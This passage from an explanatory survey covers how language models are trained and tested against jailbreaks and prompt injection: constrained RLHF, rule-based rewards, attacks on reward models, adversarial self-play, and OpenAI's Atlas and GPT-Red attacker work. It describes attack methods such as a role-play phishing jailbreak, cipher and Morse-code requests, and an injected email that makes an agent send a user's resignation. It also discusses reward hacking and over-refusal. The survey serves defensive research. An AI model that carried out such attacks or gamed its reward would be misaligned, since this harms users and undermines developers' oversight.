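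Letting the weight change during training seems to have helped. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and the moderate ones did worse on both than the full method. Harm fell much less when the cost came from a plain safe-or-unsafe classifier, so the rankings of answers within each pair were worth collecting.

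One weakness is that the limit applies to an average. If nine answers have a cost of −2 and the tenth has a cost of 10, the average is −0.8 and the assistant passes, even though the tenth answer might be a working attack tool. Safe RLHF also doesn't guarantee that the finished model stays within the limit, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out. That paper adds a guarantee that the model does so with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of the moving weight. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) doesn't change the assistant's weights and instead applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the assistant is writing.

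All of these limits depend on the accuracy of the scores, so a guarantee about the average cost doesn't cover harm that the cost model misses. In the first round of Safe RLHF, the cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test answers as harmful or harmless, but in the next two rounds accuracy was only about 85%. The test data changed along with the training data, and the new attacks may have made the answers harder to classify.

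### Written rules, checked one by one

A developer can ask raters whether an answer breaks a particular rule, instead of how harmful it is overall. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) did this for Sparrow, DeepMind's experimental chatbot, with rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". Testers tried to make Sparrow break one rule at a time, and the researchers trained classifiers on the verdicts and used the classifiers in RLHF. When testers tried to make the finished model break a rule, it did so in 8% of conversations.

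OpenAI soon replaced the human raters with a model. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a GPT-4 classifier used a written rubric to sort each answer into a category. GPT-4 earned rewards for refusing prompts that OpenAI knew to be harmful and for not refusing those it knew to be safe.

Mu and colleagues turned this into a more precise system called rule-based rewards. They broke OpenAI's policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the total reward is

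R = R₀ + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ,

where R₀ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is one of these probabilities (or a combination of several), and each w is its weight.

In an invented example, R₀ gives the phishing email 2 points and a brief refusal 0.5. The grader assigns a 95% probability that the email contains forbidden content, which has a weight of −4, so the email's total is 2 − 0.95 × 4 = −1.8. It assigns a 98% probability that the other answer is a refusal, which has a weight of 1.5 for this kind of prompt, so the refusal's total is 0.5 + 0.98 × 1.5 = 1.97. A refusal that also lectures the user would lose some of these points.

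To find the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four answers to each prompt: an ideal one, two flawed ones and one with forbidden content. They then adjusted the weights until, as far as possible, each better answer scored at least a point higher than each worse one. There are only about 20 weights for each type of response, so fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop. Getting an accurate grader is harder. The largest one judged 93.6% of the statements correctly on average, and the smallest only 43.8%.

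Researchers who knew the policy well compared the resulting assistants without knowing which was which:

| Training data for the reward | No forbidden content | Harmless requests answered | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The combined score counts a harmful answer and a needless refusal as equally bad. On this score, the assistant trained on human ratings did worse than one with no safety training, even after Mu and colleagues had fixed the imbalance described above. A developer who worries mainly about severe harm might still choose the assistant trained on human ratings (second row). On unsafe requests from a public collection of real chats, an automated check found no forbidden content in 99.8% of its answers, compared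 with 96.0% for rule-based rewards and 69.3% for helpfulness training alone.

In this system, Mu and colleagues used people's labels on 518 answers to tune and test the grader's instructions, not to train a reward model. When the policy changes, the developer can rewrite a rule and refit the weights instead of paying for thousands of new verdicts. Adding the rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety data made the assistant safer and less prone to refuse harmless requests.

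Long lists of rules create a new problem because most of the rules are irrelevant to any given answer. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) gives the example of a rule about animal protection and a conversation about cybercrime. When asked for a score between 0 and 1, the grading model nearly always returned 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers instead asked the model whether the answer followed the rule, and used its probability of "Yes" minus its probability of "No" as the score. For an irrelevant rule, both probabilities were low, so the rule had little effect.

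Rule-by-rule grading is still in use, with more elaborate rules. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) turns a constitution like Anthropic's into separate rubric items. For each item, a grading model is given worked examples, writes out its reasoning and picks a level on a scale. It can also mark the item as not applicable if nothing in the conversation bears on it. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains reasoning models on several safety rewards graded by GPT-4o. It reports that Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model, went from 84% to 100% safe answers on a jailbreak benchmark. A perfect score mostly means that the benchmark is too easy to reveal the remaining failures. OpenAI's reward for GPT-5, which multiplies helpfulness by safety, is also based on grading answers against a written policy.

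### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant on the pairs themselves. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss, but replaces the gap between two scores with

β·[ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B))].

Here π(A) is the probability the assistant gives to all of answer A, π₀(A) is the same probability before training, and β is a setting, often around 0.1. Before training, the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the safe answer twice as likely and the phishing email 1,000 times less likely, the gap becomes 0.1 × ln 2,000, or 0.76, and the loss falls to 0.38.

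Unlike the loss in supervised fine-tuning, the DPO formula includes the phishing email. But if the safe answer became half as likely and the email 4,000 times less likely, the gap and the loss would be the same. The assistant would have learned to avoid that email without learning the safe answer, and it might write something else that nobody has reviewed. The arithmetic of wrong labels applies here too, because the loss is the same function of the gap.

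DPO is simpler and takes less compute than training two models. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adapts it to safety limits by adding the kind of constraint that Safe RLHF uses. However, DPO in its basic form learns only from stored answers, while a reward model can also score new ones. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, add that a separate reward model handles data unlike its training set better and that developers can reuse it to rank or filter answers. A developer with a large log and a frequently changing assistant will therefore probably want a separate reward model.

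### Answers unlike the training data

Reward models are still far from reliable on unfamiliar answers. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write bad answers that a chosen reward model would score highly. They had no perfect measure of quality, so they looked for answers that that model scored highly and a second reward model scored very low.

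The attack worked on three of the best reward models of the time. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human judges found the highly rated answer worse in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the reward model.

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a leading benchmark. They found meaningless text that it scored at 43.8 on average, compared with 17.5 for answers written by GPT-5. Random text got a negative score, so the reward model doesn't give high scores to all nonsense. It has specific weaknesses that a search can find, and reinforcement learning is such a search. An assistant trained for long enough on a faulty reward can learn to raise its score instead of helping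 the user.

Filters trained on safety labels can have a similar weakness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the safety classifier that did best overall was right on 91% of public benchmark prompts but only 34% of 145 newly written ones. Using it as a reward would give the assistant wrong signals on most of the new prompts.

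A reward model can be fixed in much the same way as an assistant, by finding its failures and training on them. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the reward model's training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better than an adversarial one. They trained a new reward model, attacked it, added what they found and trained again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. With the improved reward model, RLHF kept improving the assistant for two to three times as many steps before the assistant's quality declined.

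This took about three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF. Adding more adversarial pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar. The method can't find errors that both reward models share. These attacks target quality rather than safety, and the reward model's score on the safety part of a standard benchmark barely changed, from 85.4% to 85.1%.

Pathmanathan and Huang looked for failures closer to those in a safety log, using *BeaverTails* and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, they generated variants of good answers that the reward model scored too low and variants of bad answers that it scored too high. They chose these pairs on the theory that they influence the reward model most. Adding the corrected variants made the reward model more robust, on average, when another model padded the answers,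 repeated or capitalized harmful phrases, or misspelled harmful words. Accuracy on unaltered answers did not fall.

A reward model that handles some superficial changes to an answer may still fail on others. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trained reward models to ignore irrelevant features of an answer, but on a benchmark of reworded and reformatted texts, the best of them picked the right answer only 72.7% of the time.

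### ARES: repairing the reward model first

If the assistant writes a phishing email and the reward model scores it highly, reinforcement learning will make such emails more common, so adding the prompt to the practice set would make things worse. *ARES*, an Amazon project by Liang, Ma and colleagues, looks for cases where both models fail and fixes the reward model before retraining the assistant.

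#### Finding the failures

A language model with its refusals removed, called the Safety Mentor, writes the attack prompts. Each one combines a harmful topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. In one example, a digital forensics expert asks for the tools and steps to make a realistic fake video to educate a jury. For each prompt, the Mentor also writes a harmful answer and a safe one. A safety classifier discards prompts that aren't harmful.

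The assistant then answers the prompt, and a judge model rates its answer from 0 (a complete refusal) to 5 (a catastrophic breach). The reward model scores the assistant's answer as well as the Mentor's two answers. Liang and colleagues distinguish three types of failure and treat each differently:

| What fails | What happens | What it is used for |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | The assistant answers safely, but the reward model gives the Mentor's harmful answer a high score | Pairs for the reward model |
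| Assistant only | The assistant gives a harmful answer, and the reward model scores it low | Practice prompts for the assistant |
| Both | The assistant gives a harmful answer, and the reward model scores it high | Both |

When an attack works, the system raises the chance of reusing that attack's ingredients by up to 40%. The increase is largest when the answer is very harmful and the reward model scores it very highly. The system also favors related ingredients, so a successful deepfake attack leads to more attempts at other kinds of deception. A cap prevents the system from using any one ingredient too often.

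#### Repair and results

Liang and colleagues first fine-tuned the reward model on the new pairs, mixed with general helpfulness data and examples that discourage over-refusal. They then trained the assistant, Qwen3-1.7B, on the prompts it had failed, using the repaired reward model to score its answers. The process took 13 hours on eight processors, including nine hours to find 4,000 failures.

For comparison, they applied the same two-stage training to the same starting model with about 10,800 pairs from *PKU-SafeRLHF*, which don't target this model's weaknesses. The first four rows show the share of answers rated safe:

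| Test | Before repair | Generic pairs | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| StrongReject | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| *PKU-SafeRLHF* | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| RedTeam | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The starting model had already gone through RLHF for helpfulness. The version that its developer released scored 0.66 on HarmBench.

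The search for weak spots accounts for much of the advantage. When the Mentor chose its ingredients at random, HarmBench safety reached only 0.88, the same as with the generic pairs, though with fewer examples. Repairing the reward model also seems to help. Repairing only the assistant, with 3,000 attacks and the original reward model, gave a HarmBench safety of 0.86, while repairing both gave 0.91 with 2,000 examples. Liang and colleagues don't compare the two approaches on identical data, but the larger number of examples should favor the assistant-only repair.

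On RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark mentioned above, the repaired reward model improved from 78.7% to 94.8% on the hardest set of dangerous requests, but fell from 95.2% to 93.4% on harmless requests that the assistant should answer. The assistant's needless refusals rose from 7% to 10%.

When Liang and colleagues attacked the repaired system again, 4.3% of attempts uncovered a failure, down from 63.5%. They describe the remaining failures as mostly ambiguous cases, and they say removing the last few would make the assistant refuse too much.

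#### How far to trust the numbers

To check the judge, three security researchers labeled 100 answers from the search as safe or unsafe. They agreed with every "safe" rating and 96% of the "unsafe" ones. A second judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with 98% and 97%, respectively. These results suggest the judge is consistent, but the researchers used the same strict rubric. Only a complete refusal gets a 0, and only a 0 counts as safe. If the character in the phishing scene declined but went on to explain the warning signs, the judge might give the answer a 1 and count it as a failure. The safety scores are therefore close to refusal rates, and a model trained to give safe, useful answers could do badly on them.

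Liang and colleagues argue that the training is not circular, because the assistant trains on the reward model's scores and not the judge's. But the judge helped choose the training cases and also graded the final tests, so any blind spot it has would affect both.

The second round of attacks has a similar limitation because it used the same method as the first, and the assistant had just been trained on thousands of that method's prompts. The fall to 4.3% shows that the repair worked against attacks of this kind. ARES uses only single text prompts, and Liang and colleagues say it isn't designed to stop certain other jailbreaks, such as strings of odd characters added to the end of a request.

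## Reinforcement learning on stored and newly generated attacks

In reinforcement learning, the developer reuses only the prompt from the phishing record. The assistant writes several new answers to it, and a grader scores each one. The grader can be a reward model, a language model with written rules or, for some tasks, a short program.

An adversarial prompt is useful for training only while the model still sometimes fails on it, so logged attacks gradually stop being useful. This is why developers increasingly train a second model to write new attacks.

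### The reward and the penalty for drift

The usual goal is to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average over the prompts and the model's own answers:

r(q, y) − β·ln(π(y | q) / π₀(y | q))

Here r is the grader's score for answer y to prompt q. As in the DPO formula, π is the answer's current probability and π₀ is its probability before training. β sets the strength of the penalty for differing from the starting model.

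If training has made a safe answer 30 times as likely as before, the natural logarithm of that ratio is 3.4. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.34, and a reward of 1 falls to 0.66.

The penalty limits what training can achieve even with a perfect grader. At the optimum, a reward of 1 for safe answers and 0 for harmful ones multiplies the odds of a safe answer by exp(1/β). If the model initially writes the phishing email 90% of the time, the best possible result is 23% safe answers with β at 1, 45% with β at 0.5, and over 99.9% with β at 0.1.

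If β is very small, the model can drift toward answers that exploit the grader's mistakes, such as the gibberish that some reward models score highly. The penalty also keeps the starting model's safe answers in the same proportions. If most of them are bare refusals, training with a grader that only separates safe from unsafe will produce a model that mostly gives bare refusals.

### Why stored prompts wear out

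Many developers now use group-relative scoring, which compares several answers to the same prompt. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, give the standard formula for an answer's advantage:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes eight answers to the role-play prompt: seven safe ones with a reward of 1 and one phishing email with a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each safe answer gets an advantage of +0.38 and the email gets −2.65.

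If all eight answers are safe, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the prompt, and only the drift penalty still has an effect. If all eight answers are harmful, the advantages are also zero. The prompt is useful only when the group is mixed, and the chance of that depends on the harmful rate:

| Harmful rate | Groups of eight with both safe and harmful answers |
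|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

At a harmful rate of 0.1%, the model has to write about 1,000 answers to produce one useful group. A prompt with a harmful rate of 99% is no better than one with a rate of 1%, so training on prompts that the model almost always fails should probably start with supervised fine-tuning on a better answer.

Worn-out prompts can also do damage if the grader makes mistakes. Suppose the harmful rate has fallen to 0.1% and the grader wrongly flags 1% of safe answers. About ten of every eleven flagged answers are then safe. A lone flagged answer in a group of eight still gets the full −2.65 advantage, so the model mostly learns from this prompt to avoid safe answers.

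Finer-grained scores don't solve this. If seven answers score 0.99 and one scores 0.98, the advantages are again +0.38 and −2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. The prompt still produces a training signal, but that signal may be only noise in the grader.

A developer can slow the wear by spending more practice on the prompts the model still fails. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, keep a pool of failed cases and replay those with the highest priority:

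priority = (1 − r) + c·√(ln N / (n + 1))

Here r is the latest reward on the prompt, n is how often the system has replayed it, N is the total number of replays and c is a setting. With c at 0.5 and N at 100, a prompt with a reward of 0.25 and nine replays has a priority of 1.09. A prompt with a reward of 0.5 and no replays has a priority of 1.57, so it comes first even though the model did better on it. A prompt leaves the pool once its reward reaches a threshold.

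Before training, six attack methods succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 78% of the time on average. Training reduced this to 2.0%, compared with 5.1% when trained without replay and 4.2% with replay but without the priority rule. On Mistral3-8B, replay only lowered the average from 6.5% to 5.3%. Replay helps, but most of the improvement came from the rest of the system, which constantly generates new attacks.

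### An attacker that keeps learning

In this kind of training, an attacker model turns a harmful request into an adversarial prompt, and the assistant, usually called the defender, answers it. In the simplest version, the attacker wins exactly what the defender loses. If ρ is the attacker, π the defender and r the defender's reward, the goal is

max over π of ( min over ρ of the average r ).

The developer wants the defender that does best against whichever attacker is most effective against it. This is usually called a min–max problem, because the aim is to minimize the maximum harm an attacker can cause. Wang and colleagues use this formulation. A judge scores each answer from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance with the harmful request). The attacker's and defender's rewards always add up to 1. For example, a score of 4 gives the attacker 0.75 and the defender 0.25.

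In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue that the game between attacker and defender should not be strictly zero-sum. An attacker rewarded whenever the defender does badly can win by making it write gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. The defender's training would then focus on a problem that few real attackers care about.

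In their version, the attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request without changing its meaning. It earns a reward if the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. For example, it might reword the bank trainer's request until the defender refuses it. The game therefore produces both jailbreaks and harmless prompts that look harmful, and the defender trains on both. Each model also has its own drift penalty, and the attacker's penalty keeps its prompts close to readable text.

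Researchers disagree about whether one model should both attack and defend. Paulus and colleagues use two models, arguing that a model able to write harmful attacks when asked is by definition unsafe as a defender. Wen and colleagues also use two, arguing that opposite goals pull a single set of weights in conflicting directions. Wang and colleagues use one, and in their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, using separate models instead raised the average attack success rate from 2.0% to 6.2%. This supports sharing a model within their system, but the objection remains that the finished assistant has also practiced writing jailbreaks.

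Another choice is whether to train the two models in turn or together. Wen and colleagues freeze one while the other learns. Paulus and colleagues update both at every step because they consider taking turns inefficient and potentially unstable.

Wen and colleagues also prove that a defender never gives a harmful answer if a safe answer, such as a refusal, is always available and the defender gives its best possible answer to every possible prompt. This is not very reassuring in practice, because the defender trains only on prompts that this particular attacker writes, and "harmful" means whatever the grader classifies as harmful.

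### From human attackers to trained ones

The cycle of attacking a model and retraining it on the successful attacks is older than chatbots like ChatGPT. In *Build it break it fix it for dialogue safety* (2019), Emily Dinan and colleagues had people write offensive messages that a classifier failed to catch, then retrained the classifier on them. Human attackers adapt well, but each round takes a lot of paid work.

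*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a Meta project first released in 2023, replaced the human attackers with a model after the first step. It began with about 1,700 handwritten prompts and a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model with little safety training. The attacker model learned to write variations on the prompts that had worked in the previous round. The target model then trained on its own answers to the new prompts, keeping only those that scored well on both safety and helpfulness. Each round updated both models, using supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

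After four rounds, the violation rate on a separate set of handwritten prompts had fallen from 31.4% to 4.8%, as measured by the same safety reward model that had selected the training answers. This is a reduction of about 85%. Human reviewers found a smaller reduction of about 54%, from 17.2% to 8.0%.

The attacks became less effective here too. About 30% of the attacker's own prompts worked in the first two rounds, 20% in the third and 10% in the fourth. Ge and colleagues write that it then became hard to find enough training data for another round, and they suggest bringing in other attack methods or people.

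In *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train both the attacker and the target on preference pairs. In each round, the attacker wrote five prompts from each of 5,000 starting points, and the target answered each prompt five times, for 125,000 answers. The attacker was then trained on pairs of one successful and one failed prompt, and the target on pairs of one safe and one harmful answer to the same prompt. Both models started from Llama-3-8B, and the target had no safety training at first.

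Diao and colleagues then tested every version of the attacker against every version of the target. The table shows the attack success rates:

| Attacker | Original target | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

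The original attacker succeeds against the final target 3.1% of the time, but the newest attacker succeeds 74.0% of the time. A developer who kept only the first round's attacks as a test would have reported the 3.1%, which makes the model look almost immune. The last column shows that the target did improve, since the newest attacker succeeds less often against the final target than against any earlier one, but the attacker improved faster.

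Training in rounds also made better use of the data. When Diao and colleagues trained the original target model once on the data from all three rounds, its attack success rate on their test set was 26.8%, compared with 7.0% for the model trained round by round. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, as DPO does, also helped. One round of DPO cut the rate from 62.2% to 21.4%, whereas the rate was 67.9% after supervised fine-tuning on the same data.

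### MAGIC

Wen and colleagues' system uses group-relative scoring for both the attacker and the defender. Safety-trained models often refuse to write attacks, so the system first trains the attacker with supervised fine-tuning on examples of 20 known ways to rewrite a request, including the reasoning behind each rewrite. The game then uses 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless requests. While the defender trains, the attacker rewrites each request once and the defender writes a group of answers. While the attacker trains, it writes a group of rewrites for each request and the defender answers each one.

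The defender's reward has two parts. The defender gains points for an answer the grader considers safe and loses points for one it considers harmful. The defender also gains points for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses points for doing the opposite. The attacker gets the negative of the total, plus a small reward for keeping its reasoning separate from the prompt the defender sees.

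The second part of the reward, like the judge in *ARES*, favors refusals over safe alternatives. If the grader doesn't count a safe alternative as a refusal and the two parts have equal weights, they cancel out for that response, and a bare refusal scores higher.

After training, the success rate of adversarial prompts against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 36.5% to 2.3% in one public test. Qwen3Guard graded this test and had also supplied the training rewards. In a separate test judged by GPT-4o, the success rates of five outside attack methods fell from 44–75% to 11–55%. The two tests used different attacks and different judges, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between their results comes from the defender having learned what Qwen3Guard rewards.

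Wen and colleagues also trained versions without parts of the game:

| Training | Attacks that succeed (WildJailbreak) | Harmless prompts in the style of an attack that get an answer (WildJailbreak) | Harmless requests that sound dangerous that get an answer (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Plain harmful requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Attacker that doesn't learn | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
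| Attacker that learns (full system) | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

Training against a frozen attacker, or with no attacker, reduced the attack success rate more than the full system, in which the attacker also learns, but the full system kept the model more useful. The version without an attacker refused half of the harmless prompts that were written like attacks. The version with a frozen attacker did worse on a general test, where its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 23.5%, compared with 33.2% for the full system and 33.7% before training. These results support using a learning attacker to preserve usefulness, which is not the reason its supporters usually give.

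### The Atlas response loop

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company uses such an attacker to protect ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. Any email or page the agent opens may contain a prompt injection.

OpenAI trained a language model with reinforcement learning to attack this agent. Before the attacker settles on an injection, it can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns a full record of its reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again. Outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning, which gives the internal attacker an advantage. In OpenAI's demonstration, the user asks for an out-of-office reply, and an injected email gets the agent to send the user's resignation to the CEO instead.

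When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains updated versions of the agent against it, prioritizing attacks that the current agent fails to resist. This priority also suits group-relative scoring, because the agent learns little from attacks it already resists. One such round produced a new version of the model, which OpenAI had released to all Atlas users by December 2025. The company also uses the recorded attacks to improve its monitoring, the agent's standing instructions and other safeguards.

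OpenAI says it can also use this loop to imitate techniques it sees outside attackers use, and strengthen its defenses in response. A logged attack then serves as a model for many new ones instead of as a single training prompt. That should help when few attacks have been logged, and it may also reduce the need to train on customers' own text.

OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. It gives no figures for how much the new version of the agent improved. It expects that prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never be fully solved.

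### GPT-Red

By July 2026, OpenAI had used this approach at a much larger scale. It built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, with about as much computing power as it had used to train its recent GPT-5 models with reinforcement learning.

OpenAI argues that generating new attacks is worth the resources because stored collections are small, including those drawn from language models and real traffic. Models quickly learn the specific patterns in these collections and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. The problem is worse for more capable models, because they can do more kinds of work, which gives attackers more places to attack.

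#### How the game works

GPT-Red's main training covers both indirect prompt injections and the direct kind, which users write themselves. OpenAI didn't write the tasks from scratch. It took ordinary training tasks, such as searching the web or fixing code, and added an opening for an attacker. For an agent task, one round of the game goes as follows:

1. The system picks a task, a defender and a place where an outsider could plausibly write something, such as the body of an email.
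2. GPT-Red receives a goal, for example to get the defender to leak simulated private data.
3. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the defender, sees what happens and submits a final version.
4. Automated checks reject attacks that break the rules of the scenario, and a rejected attack earns nothing.
5. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
6. Both models receive their rewards, and training updates both.

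The attacker's reward depends on whether a permitted attack achieves its goal. The defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing the original task. These rewards are not exact opposites, because an agent that stops working at the first suspicious sentence would defeat the attack but leave the user's task undone.

GPT-Red also trains on jailbreaks, to a lesser extent. For these, a grader measures how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it. OpenAI rejects prompts in which the attacker supplies the forbidden content and asks only for a change of form, because the user would learn nothing new from the answer.

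OpenAI found that attackers in such games also often exploited ambiguities in the instructions or in the program that checks the answer, so a defender could lose without doing anything clearly wrong. A defender trained on many such losses could learn strange behavior, so the checks in step 4 are important.

#### Keeping the attacks varied

Attackers trained to succeed tend to repeat themselves. OpenAI had noted in earlier work that automated red-teaming systems often reused known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. In its first self-play runs, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks when it faced only one defender.

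OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different strengths. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. When OpenAI trained an attacker against a frozen defender, the attacker improved mainly against that defender and did worse against others.

In smaller experiments, OpenAI also compared defenders trained against an attacker that didn't learn, one that didn't learn but could test its drafts, and one that learned during the game. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and was the most robust on tests not used in training.

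#### What GPT-5.6 learned from it

OpenAI used the finished GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6, its next model. The company's announcement says earlier versions of GPT-Red had contributed to every production model since GPT-5.3, while the paper says since GPT-5.2. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-Red, to keep outsiders from using its capabilities.

The results for GPT-5.6 depend a great deal on who wrote the attacks:

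| Test | Result | Source of the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeed | GPT-Red |
| OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark | One-sixth as many failures as the best production model four months earlier | Not stated |
| "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks | 95.9% resisted, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 | A trained attacker from OpenAI's own runs |
| Prompt injections in the scenarios of a public challenge | Under 4% succeed | GPT-Red |
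| Strong attacks, datasets and a whole domain kept out of training | Between just over 50% and 89% resisted | GPT-Red |
| Stored attacks from the same public challenge | All resisted, after OpenAI corrected one grading error | People |

The sixfold improvement was probably also measured on attacks from OpenAI's own attackers, because they supplied five of the paper's six direct-injection benchmarks. GPT-5.6 also improved on the sixth, TensorTrust, which comes from outside OpenAI.

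The 0.05% success rate is the most impressive result but the least informative about other attackers, because GPT-5.6 also trained on attacks from GPT-Red. OpenAI measured the rate in settings kept out of training, so memorized prompts don't explain it, but the model may have learned to recognize patterns in GPT-Red's attacks. The rate is also per attempt, so an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

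The held-out tests are harder. For one of them, OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. For others, it excluded whole datasets and all agentic coding tasks from training. On some of these tests, close to half of the attacks succeeded, although OpenAI says mistakes in the labels and grading prevent any model from getting a perfect score.

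The perfect score on the public challenge is the only prompt-injection result in the table that involves human attackers. It shows that some of what GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red's attacks carries over to attacks written by people. But these people wrote their attacks before GPT-5.6 existed and could not adjust them when they failed, so the test was much easier than one with attackers who adapt.

None of these results cover jailbreaks. OpenAI says GPT-Red has so far trained less on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks. The phishing prompt is a jailbreak, so the smaller experiments with open models are still the more relevant evidence for it.

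## Whether training on known attacks protects against new ones

GPT-5.6 resists nearly all of GPT-Red's direct injections, but close to half of the attacks succeeded on some tests OpenAI kept out of training. Attacks can be new in several ways, and training that protects against one kind of new attack may do little against another.

### New wording, new techniques and new settings

Suppose a developer has trained a model to decline the role-play phishing prompt. The next attacker might change only the wording, by giving the role-play a different character and victim. They might change the technique, by dropping the role-play and sending the request in Morse code. Or they might change the setting, by trying the old role-play on a version of the model that can send the email itself. Safety training doesn't always carry over to new settings, as Anthropic found when models trained almost entirely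 on conversations misbehaved in tests with software tools.

| What is new | What a test needs |
|---|---|
| Wording | Unseen prompts from attack families in the training set, without near-copies of training prompts |
| Technique | Whole attack families that are absent from training |
| Setting | Tools, tasks or datasets that are absent from training, combined with familiar techniques |

If a test changes the technique and the setting together, a failure doesn't show which change caused it.

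Any of these tests can use stored prompts or an adaptive attacker, who revises the attack after seeing how the trained model responds. Stored prompts show whether old attacks still work, while an adaptive attacker shows how hard it is to find an attack that works. Defenses that did well on fixed sets of attacks have often failed against adaptive attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 such defenses, most with attack success rates above 90%, although the rates originally reported for the majority were near zero.

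### Variations on a known attack

Protection against new wording is the easiest to achieve. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed a developer had seen only one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. They had a language model write 1,000 imitations of each example that asked for other harmful things, then fine-tuned a filter on these imitations and on ordinary user prompts. This cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240.

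The researchers also altered each strategy. For example, the filter had trained on requests in a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes, and the altered version used Morse code. The filter cut the success rate of these variants to less than 1/15 of what it had been. A simpler defense, in which a language model wrote text-matching patterns to catch the known attacks, also worked well on the original strategies but lost much more of its effect on the variants than the filter did.

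Morse code could count as a new wording of the cipher strategy or as a new technique, depending on how broadly the developer defines an attack family. Results on "unseen" attacks in two papers may therefore come from tests of very different difficulty.

### Leaving out whole attack families

Studies that leave whole attack families out of training disagree sharply. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on nine successful attack methods and tested them on a tenth, leaving out each method in turn. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than random guessing. *PromptSleuth* (2025) likewise found that a small model fine-tuned to detect known prompt injections did very well on familiar patterns but much worse on new styles.

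By contrast, the detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) caught 99.98% of attacks from families left out of its training, with no false alarms. But all four families aimed to make a model reveal its hidden instructions, so they probably had more in common than the ten jailbreak methods did, which would make leaving one out an easier test.

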